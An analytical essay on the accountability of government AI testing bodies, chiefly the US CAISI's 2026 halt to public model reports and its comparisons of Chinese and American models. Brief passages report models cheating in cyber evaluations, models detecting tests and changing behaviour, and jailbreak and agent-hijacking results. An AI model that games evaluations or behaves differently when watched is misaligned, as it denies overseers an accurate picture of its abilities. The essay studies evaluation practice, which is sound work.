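# Holding government AI evaluators to account when they understate risk or favour a developer

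## What government AI evaluators do and how they can mislead

Several governments now run bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. These bodies report their findings to ministers, developers and sometimes the public. A "government-linked evaluator" is any body that tests AI models and is part of a government, funded by a government or working under a government's authority. Outsiders can rarely check the findings because the tests often involve unreleased models and the evaluators keep some of their methods secret for good reason. If an evaluator understates a danger or treats one company more leniently than another, the people who rely on its findings have little to compare them with.

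### The American, British and European bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in Transformer, put the figure at about $15 million for 2026 by including half of a two-year federal loan, and said the British body had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Both accounts imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

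CAISI cannot require anyone to give it a model. No statute sets out its role, and nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on its findings. It works through voluntary agreements, the first two of which, with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, by which time the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the same staff must test American models and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. These jobs can conflict, though that does not prove bias, because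 an official who finds something alarming in an American model also gives foreign regulators an argument for regulation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the department's annual report (DSIT, 2026), AISI has more than 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 models and has access agreements with the major developers. Ministers set it up in November 2023 without legislation, as Rost (2026) noted in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. It has no power to compel access or block a release.

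The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. A Commission official gave its size as 145 staff in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, where another interviewee said that only about 35 of them work on enforcement. It alone of the three has legal force behind it. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor set out in *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It can also commission outside experts to do the testing, with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

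### Understating risk and favouring a developer

An evaluator understates risk when it leaves readers with a lower estimate of danger than its own evidence supports. It can do this through a false statement, an omission, a narrow scope, a weak test or silence. A weak test that finds nothing alarming leaves the risk unknown, so testers who present the result as reassuring go beyond their evidence, even if they have no alarming findings to suppress.

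An evaluator favours a developer when it gives one company laxer tests, kinder wording, better access or more convenient timing than another company in the same position. Companies can differ in ways that justify different treatment. For example, testers have some reason to be stricter with a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run and modify the model, because it cannot take them back. Understating risk and favouring a developer can also occur separately. An evaluator could play down every company's risks equally, or it could describe one company's model accurately and be needlessly harsh about a rival's.

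### From access agreement to published report

The AI Security Institute (AISI) described its working methods in some detail in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote before changing its name. Its practice has changed since then, but the steps probably still come in much the same order, and a finding can be distorted at nearly every step.

Evaluators depend on the access that developers give them. AISI's testers ask for more than customers will get, including a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, the means to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's engineers. NIST reported that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Any access a developer withholds limits every later result, and readers can't allow for those limits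 if they don't know the terms of access. In the United States, the terms are hard to find out. The Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the 2026 agreements without explanation, according to Transformer. In August, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, but it had still not released the framework in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

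Next the evaluator settles the scope. AISI's early list covered misuse, effects on society, models acting without supervision, and the strength of safeguards. NIST says CAISI's present remit is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Under that remit, a model could get a clean report even though nobody had checked whether it manipulates its users. Scope also matters within a single field. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance could vary greatly from one kind of cyber task to another, so a poor score on one kind is little evidence of how the model would do on the rest.

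AISI then writes most of the report before it has seen the model. Staff draft and approve the background, methods, scoring rules and even the sort of headline they expect, a practice scientists call preregistration. This makes it harder to drop an inconvenient test later, because doing so means departing from a written plan, but it protects outsiders only if someone outside AISI can see that plan.

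Evaluators test models in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and write-up. If they suggest a worrying jump over the previous best model, testers spend a week or two on manual work, and then several weeks on tests with outside experts and perhaps trials with human volunteers. This saves effort, but a false negative in an early tier means that nobody runs the later ones. AISI listed this as an open problem in its early account of its testing. The problem is worse when a developer is in a hurry to release.

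A great deal turns on elicitation, the effort that testers make, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts, to bring out what a model can do. AISI's plan fixes the general approach but leaves the final prompts and settings open until the model arrives, so this is also the stage that the plan pins down least. The best evidence of how much it matters comes from the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026). Its researchers gave models larger and larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes as it works. About 8% of the tasks in their set of cyber exercises yielded only at 10 million tokens or more. They also estimated the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, at which the leading models have an 80% chance of success. With 2.5 million tokens per task the answer was roughly 2 hours, and with 50 million it was 14. An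 evaluator could publish either number in good conscience. (More budget does not always help: on a set of healthcare questions every model levelled off within its usual allowance.)

The choice of comparison can also mislead, because a score means little until testers set it beside a human's or another model's. The same researchers found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so a tight budget makes a new model look closer to its predecessors than it is. In the tiered system, that comparison also determines how thoroughly testers examine the new model. Testers also choose how much tuning each model gets. If they spend a week tuning one company's model and an afternoon on another's, the second company gets a milder safety report even though every score in it is accurate.

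Before release, AISI reports its results to the developer. The developer can then catch mistakes and close the holes that testers found, which is much of the reason for testing early. But it can also argue for milder wording, and the discussion need not include anyone who would argue for stronger wording. Some findings then appear in the developer's own publications, where the developer has at least some say over how they are presented. Transformer noted that the safety documents for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI.

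An evaluator's superiors may also influence its findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reported critics' worry that findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry, as well as the hope that closeness to the president would bring the centre attention and money. The critics did not point to a report that had been changed.

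The final step is publication, which an evaluator can skip, as CAISI has largely done since the administration stopped its model assessment reports in June 2026. Evaluators can have a legitimate reason to withhold findings, because a full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon would help anyone who tried the same thing. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials withheld a finding for security or because it was embarrassing.

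### How a true sentence can understate a danger

Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. The chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and in fifty attempts it is about 92%. A tester could truthfully write either that the model fails 95% of the time or that anyone willing to try ten times has a 40% chance of success. The first figure matters to a company that wants a dependable assistant, but an attacker who can try all night and needs to succeed only once cares about the second.

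The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model fails for the same reason every time, ten attempts reveal little more than one, and testers can only find out whether it does by running them. An honest team can also miss the ability by running too few attempts. At a 5% success rate, ten attempts produce no successes in 60% of cases, and testers would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The AI Security Institute says its outside experts usually try each scenario once when they probe a model by hand.

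Real results can be framed in the same way. AISI reported that Mythos, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps of a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In a personal blog post, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley called that a 70% failure rate and calculated that a human expert would be cheaper. At the same rate, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 97% chance of at least one complete success. Bowley also gave the raw count, so readers could calculate the second figure themselves. An official summary that gave only the failure rate would leave readers without that count.

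### Distortion, pressure, dependence and error

The same misleading sentence can have quite different causes, and a remedy for one does little about another.

The simplest case is deliberate distortion, where someone who knows what the results show changes or hides them. An investigator must be able to read the original records to catch this, and a penalty is needed to deter it.

Pressure is harder to see because it can work without an order. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started running CAISI. Transformer linked his removal in part to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Staff who saw this could infer how favourably to write about Anthropic's next model. Secure tenure for the director, a role fixed in law and a duty to publish would address the source of the problem better than punishing those staff for a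 slanted report.

An evaluator that can test only the models developers choose to lend has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if nobody acts in bad faith or applies pressure. That access is easily interrupted. In the autumn of 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, saying it wanted American systems secure before partners saw the models, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The administration then dropped the request, as The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh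 and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and concludes that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

Nobody suggested that AISI had provoked this by being too critical, and there is no sign that it softened a report to get the models back, but it still has an incentive to do so. Rost pointed out that when a developer refuses access, nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. The direct remedy is a legal power to obtain models. An easier one would be to require that every refusal be made public, so that refusing has some consequence for the company.

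Honest error is probably the most common cause of misleading evaluations, given how new the methods are. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. Errors can also go in the other direction. Rost cited research in which models could tell, with up to 80% accuracy, that they were being tested, and changed their behaviour. Open methods, having a second team repeat the work, and quick correction without penalty all help. Heavy punishment would do harm because it teaches people to hide mistakes.

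These causes are very hard to tell apart from outside. If a report relies on a token budget far too small for the task, someone may have picked the budget to flatter the developer, a superior may have set an impossible deadline, the developer may have delivered the model late, or the testers may not have known that a larger budget would matter. The published score would be the same in each case. An investigator could identify the cause only by examining the working records and questioning the people who made them.

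### Five questions about accountability

Rost borrows an account of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which has three conditions. Others can observe what the body does, a competent forum can require it to justify itself, and that forum can impose consequences. For evaluators it helps to divide these more finely:

1. Who can detect the fault?
2. Who can complain about it?
3. Who can investigate it with access to the raw results, meaning the record of each attempt, the prompts and budgets, the grading and the earlier drafts?
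4. Who can order a correction?
5. Who can impose a consequence?

The finer division is useful because different people may hold each power. An auditor might be able to read every transcript but not change the report, while a legislature might be able to cut the evaluator's budget without seeing a transcript. Rost, who rated several arrangements alone and with that caveat, judged AISI's accountability "adequate" because of its published reports, its open-source testing software and scrutiny by a parliamentary committee. None of those gives an outsider the raw results of a disputed test.

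The answers may also depend on which way the evaluator erred. A developer learns at once of a verdict it thinks too harsh. It has its own test results to compare with the official ones, a commercial reason to object and often a chance to comment before publication. People exposed to an understated risk may never learn that the report exists, and if they are harmed, they may have no way to connect the harm to a test that someone ran with too few resources two years earlier.

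That would bias the public record towards reassurance even if every evaluator were honest. For example, ten reports might be too harsh and ten too mild. If developers get eight of the harsh ones corrected and nobody notices the mild ones, ten mild reports and two harsh ones remain uncorrected. These numbers are invented, but the bias would arise as long as most effective complaints came from developers with a grievance.

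Lenient evaluations may not go unchallenged. A company has good reason to protest when a competitor is treated leniently, and journalists, former staff or a second evaluator may notice what a report left out. A foreign developer may have a strong motive to object but nobody who is obliged to listen. We can test whether these checks work by looking at cases where an official body was too lenient and asking who found out, how long it took, and whether anyone could make the body change its findings.

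## The halt to public reports at the US testing centre

In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The White House had already removed one director, and a second resigned in July. Much of the public record comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters, because the government has explained few of its decisions about the centre.

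### April to November 2026

The Commerce Department said little about why Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted only four days as director in April. Its official account, reported in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), was that it had "decided to move in a different direction" during his onboarding. The Washington Post reported, and MeriTalk repeated, that the White House acted once it realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

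On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the announcement a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The page announcing the agreements was gone within days. According to *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), a person familiar with the matter told Axios that staff were ordered to take it down and given no explanation. The White House and Commerce declined to say on the record why the page was gone or whether the programme was continuing. It probably was, since in June *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, still counted all three companies among those with agreements. Deleting the page did not hide much, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands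 Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) was still describing its contents a month later.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave three bodies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. The NSA's director decides what counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. A developer can then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners.

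The order does not mention CAISI. The three bodies must consult NIST's director when designing the process, but NIST is not among those the NSA's director consults when making the determination. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and will learn the result only "as appropriate". Developers could therefore lose their usual chance to contest a harsh verdict.

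A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The centre was to continue testing and share its results inside government. Gizmodo's summary of the story named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

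Such a pause should end once the order is in effect. The 60 days ran out on 1 August, and the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework that month. In November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after he started. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had introduced Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Quartz (2026) noted that the department gave no reason for his departure. Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST for less than three weeks, also became acting head of CAISI. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still hadn't in November.

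In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story, the officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around April. If Cairncross accepted, by June he was helping to run CAISI with Commerce's consent, and his instruction looks less like an outsider overruling the department.

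Two former officials described an informal reporting line to the Associated Press in November, which fits this account but is vaguer. Officials can set up such a line without a public order or a change to the organisation chart, so outsiders may struggle to work out who made a decision.

### What CAISI published after June

It isn't quite true that the centre stopped publishing. NIST keeps a list of its publications, and in early December the list showed three assessments of AI models from after the halt:

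- GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI finished this assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).
- Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI tested it jointly with the British institute and released the results on 23 July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
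- GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

The list also had two pieces of guidance for people who build and test models, but no assessment of an American model. So either the pause ended for Chinese models after about five weeks, or it never covered them.

The silence on American models is real, but most of it predates June. CAISI's earlier public assessments under that name were also about Chinese models: two reports on DeepSeek, in September 2025 and May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a model that it tested in November 2025. The nearest thing in the list to a report on an American model is a test before release that the centre ran with the British institute. That dates from before June 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute and had testing agreements only with Anthropic and OpenAI. (The list has gaps, since it leaves out the Kimi K2 Thinking report,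 so it may also omit something on an American model.)

NIST announced in May that the centre had *completed* more than 40 evaluations, and AI Law Wiki (2026) used the same word in its summary. NIST did not claim to have published 40 reports, and its list has only a handful from before that date. CAISI was already keeping most of its results from the public before it was told to stop publishing. The reporting doesn't establish whether the instruction blocked particular drafts on American models or forbade something CAISI rarely did anyway.

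The reports on Chinese models include some American results for comparison. The summary on GLM-5.2 compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The text on Kimi K3 refers to the "most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Readers learn that some American models are much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but not which companies made them or how well their safeguards work.

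CAISI's reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. Representative Ro Khanna, citing press coverage, complained in August that the latest ones no longer covered censorship and propaganda. The testers of Kimi K3 explained that Moonshot's hosting of the model had limited them to a selection of cyber tests. The key findings on GLM-5.2 do not mention censorship either, and they come with no such explanation.

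These accounts describe withheld reports, a deleted web page and perhaps a dropped topic, but none documents an altered finding. Withholding the reports understated risk only if the evidence in them was worse than what readers already believed. Readers can't check that, and CAISI may have found American models less dangerous than people feared.

The missing reports also make it hard to judge whether the government favoured a developer. In the same week as the Journal's story, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it. Anthropic's models may have been more dangerous, or the company may just have had worse relations with the White House. Comparable test results for the two companies' models would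 help greatly in deciding between these explanations. CAISI may well have some, as it seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the model went offline. But Transformer found that these tests had little influence on what happened. Amazon, by contrast, took its own safety concerns about Anthropic directly to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

### Why officials may have wanted the reports stopped

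The Journal's sources gave security as the reason, and it is a serious one. Officials feared that models such as Mythos could help people attack computer networks or build biological weapons. Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, and national security officials argued that intelligence agencies should evaluate such models before release. A detailed public account of what an unreleased model can break into would show attackers where to look before anyone had fixed the flaws. Developers also lend evaluators their unreleased models in confidence.

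But this justifies withholding details or delaying a report until the model is out, which doesn't obviously extend to publishing nothing about a model that anyone can already use. CAISI publicly reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the model's weights. If officials could make that safe to publish, they could probably publish a similar summary for an American model on general sale.

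Rivalry between agencies best explains the timing. In May, Axios described a dispute over whether testing belonged in the civilian Commerce Department or on the national security side of government. An order then put the security side in charge of measuring models' hacking abilities. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Regular public reports from CAISI would have given outsiders something to compare with the new classified verdicts, so the people setting up the classified process had a reason to want the reports stopped.

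The rivalry had more than two sides. The Journal described the order as a win for both Bessent and Cairncross, but within weeks Axios reported that they were clashing. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency. It was also unclear whether the order had moved the work to more capable agencies. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

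Hostility to Anthropic probably explains Burns's removal, but I find it a much less convincing explanation for the halt, which by all accounts covered every company. A White House that wanted to hurt Anthropic could have let CAISI publish its worst findings about Anthropic's models. Hostility would explain the halt only if CAISI's findings were favourable to the company, and there's no evidence on whether they were.

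As for deference to the technology industry, companies did have influence at the time. The White House had planned to issue the executive order on 21 May but pulled it at the last minute, partly because technology executives objected. The version that Trump signed cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, which CSIS took as a sign of the executives' influence. But this evidence is about the order, and nobody has reported that a company asked for the reports to stop. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI only days before the Journal's story, though a company could want a well-funded government tester and still prefer to get its results in private.

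Some people hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre attention and money, though this concerns the reporting line more than the halt. They have a point, because CAISI's independence inside Commerce had not given it much influence, and officials who work near the decision-makers might at least get a hearing. But those decision-makers would also find it easier to ask for a milder finding, and an informal arrangement would leave little record of the request.

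Security concerns and rivalry between agencies seem to me the most likely causes of the halt, and both could easily have contributed. An official who sincerely thinks publication is dangerous may also be glad to see a rival office stop publishing.

### The letters from Senator Budd and Representative Khanna

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). That qualification left the decision with the officials who had reportedly ordered the halt, and Budd asked no questions and set no deadline. His press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes the letter sound firmer than it was. In the letter, he argued that open findings help American researchers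 and companies, praised CAISI for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models, and supported the NSA's role.

Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). He is the senior Democrat on that committee, which deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He asked four questions and wanted answers by 1 September:

1. What were the specific justifications for ousting Burns and Fall, removing the page on testing agreements and blocking the assessment reports?
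2. How did the department respond to Kimi K3's security problems, and how would it prevent similar incidents with later Chinese models?
3. How would it measure and reduce the risks from advanced Chinese models while CAISI had no permanent director?
4. Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

The first question challenges the department more directly than anything else in the two letters, although it treats Fall's departure as a dismissal when Commerce had called it a resignation. The other three questions are about China. Neither Budd nor Khanna asked to see the unpublished results on American models.

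Neither man seems to have received a public reply, though officials may have answered in private. Three weeks after Budd's letter, CAISI released its report on GLM-5.2, the kind of work he had praised, but nothing links the two events. When the Associated Press asked the White House about the centre in November, it received a statement about the president's AI plans but no specific answers.

### Who could have corrected it

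Outsiders detected the halt within a week of the executive order because officials talked to a newspaper. Detecting an understated danger in an unpublished report is much harder. CAISI's staff and the officials who receive the results could do it. A developer may know about its own model, but it has little reason to announce that the government found it more dangerous than the public thinks. The classified process is harder still to check from outside because, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, the benchmark is secret. Outsiders may not know where the threshold lies, let alone whether the NSA applied it equally to two companies.

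Anyone can complain, but no office has a clear duty to answer. Budd wrote to the White House and Khanna to the Commerce Secretary, which suggests it was unclear who was in charge. The executive order says it creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has judged it unfairly can't sue under the order itself. People can separately request the records under freedom-of-information law.

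The centre's own managers are best placed to investigate using the raw results, but they include or answer to the officials behind the halt. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but a single senator or a committee's senior minority member generally cannot. The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can also demand the department's records. There is no public sign that a committee or the inspector general has tried to get the unpublished assessments.

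Raman could order a correction or publish the reports if his superiors let him. Lutnick could overrule him, and in practice Cairncross and Kratsios may be able to as well, so a complaint about the halt would end up with someone who had ordered it or gone along with it. Congress could require publication by law, but the bills that would give CAISI a legal basis have not passed so far.

The president can *impose a consequence* by dismissing the officials responsible, and Congress can do so by cutting a budget. But cutting CAISI's budget would mostly punish the testers for an instruction that came from above them. Burns and Fall are the only people known to have left their posts during these events, and nobody has suggested that either misjudged a model.

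## US government comparisons of Chinese and American models

CAISI's published assessments cover Chinese models almost exclusively and generally place them behind American ones. Some critics conclude that the centre favours American developers. They could mean that CAISI measures Chinese models unfairly, that it examines only Chinese models in public, or that officials overstate its findings. CAISI has published enough numbers for outsiders to check much of its measurement, which withstands criticism better than its choice of models or its publicity.

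### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of the most capable Chinese models. The first came out on 30 September 2025, and NIST summarised it in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Testers compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, including private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. They ran the DeepSeek weights themselves, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results don't cover DeepSeek's own online service.

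The gap in ability was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also did comparable work for 35% less money on average across 13 tests. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the model as GPT-5 mini.

The security results looked worse for DeepSeek. One set of tests measured agent hijacking, in which attackers use malicious instructions to divert a model working as an assistant. In a simulated environment, R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed those instructions 12 times as often as the American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals), R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek's models also repeated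 four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

NIST's summary gives both rates for the jailbreak, but only multiples for hijacking and censorship. Twelve times as often could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company deciding whether to let a model read its email would want to know which.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement on the same page was plainly promotional. "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," he said, adding that this showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful in the full report. MeriTalk noted that CAISI described the results as preliminary, admitted to "methodological limitations" and declined to assert that any model was superior "on any specific task or in general". That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with NIST's own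 summary, which describes DeepSeek as lagging in performance, cost, security and adoption. Politicians used the bolder claims, with Representative Darin LaHood telling Axios that the report should encourage support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a "political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes AI models without the usual refusals, and so has a stake in how governments treat open weights. Hartford complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama or Mistral. This is only partly right, because the comparison included gpt-oss, an American model with open weights. But with only one such model, it is hard to tell how much of the jailbreak gap is peculiar to DeepSeek and how much is typical of open models.

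Hartford also pointed out that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias, which seems to me a stronger objection. The test counted only Communist Party narratives, so a model that repeated the US government's line on every subject would have shown no bias. CAISI could reasonably answer that it was told to look for foreign influence. In that case buyers can use the test to see which models repeat Beijing's views, but not to judge which models are politically neutral.

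The next report, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, drew finer distinctions about censorship. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. NIST was less generous about the model's ability, calling it "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1 across all domains. The two models tied at 40% on one hacking test, but Kimi scored 50.5% to DeepSeek's 36.7% on another. Kimi also had the best score of any model on one of the two mathematics tests, slightly ahead of GPT-5, which the key findings left out. The accompanying table included all these scores, so the issue is one of tone.

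### How CAISI turned test results into a single score

The most detailed comparison that critics have targeted is CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

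CAISI used a method from exam research called item response theory. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ (theta) and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ (delta). The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success, which are the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing, are e^(θ − δ). A given lead in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, however hard. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of all the models on all the tasks. CAISI then stretches the scale so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, and a 200-point lead roughly triples them.

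On this scale GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. According to the formula, if DeepSeek has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.4 mini would solve it about 43% of the time, Opus 4.6 about 76% and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The margins of error are 27 or 28 points for the three stronger models and 46 for GPT-5.4 mini, so DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is uncertain, but it clearly trails Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 if the tests are fair.

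This is the simplest version of the method, and it assumes that a single ability explains performance on everything. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objected to treating the gap between open and closed models as one number, because it hides which abilities a model has. For example, DeepSeek V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, although under this assumption Opus's 199-point lead should give it about three times DeepSeek's odds of success on every task, and so a higher score on every test.

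### Where DeepSeek V4 lost its points

CAISI gave equal weight to five domains, and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. For the nine benchmarks in its table, that works out as follows:

| Benchmark | Domain | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
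| PortBench | Software | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek is level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead on the public science and mathematics tests, and five points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. It trails badly on the first three rows, which together make up half the weight. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 hacking puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

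In this version of item response theory, a model's weighted average score determines its ability, as long as every model takes the same tests. The averages are 70.7% for Opus 4.6 and 63.1% for DeepSeek, a gap of 7.7 points before rounding. The three tests contribute 7.8 points to this gap, and the other six favour DeepSeek by 0.1 points. So the three tests account for all of DeepSeek's deficit to Opus 4.6. They also account for almost nine-tenths of its 20-point deficit to GPT-5.5.

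The weighting makes the gap larger, but Opus 4.6 would still lead by 4.8 points if all nine benchmarks counted equally. There is also a good reason not to count them equally. Mathematics would then make up a third of the total, and the mathematics tests are too easy to separate the leading models, since every model in the table scored at least 90% on them.

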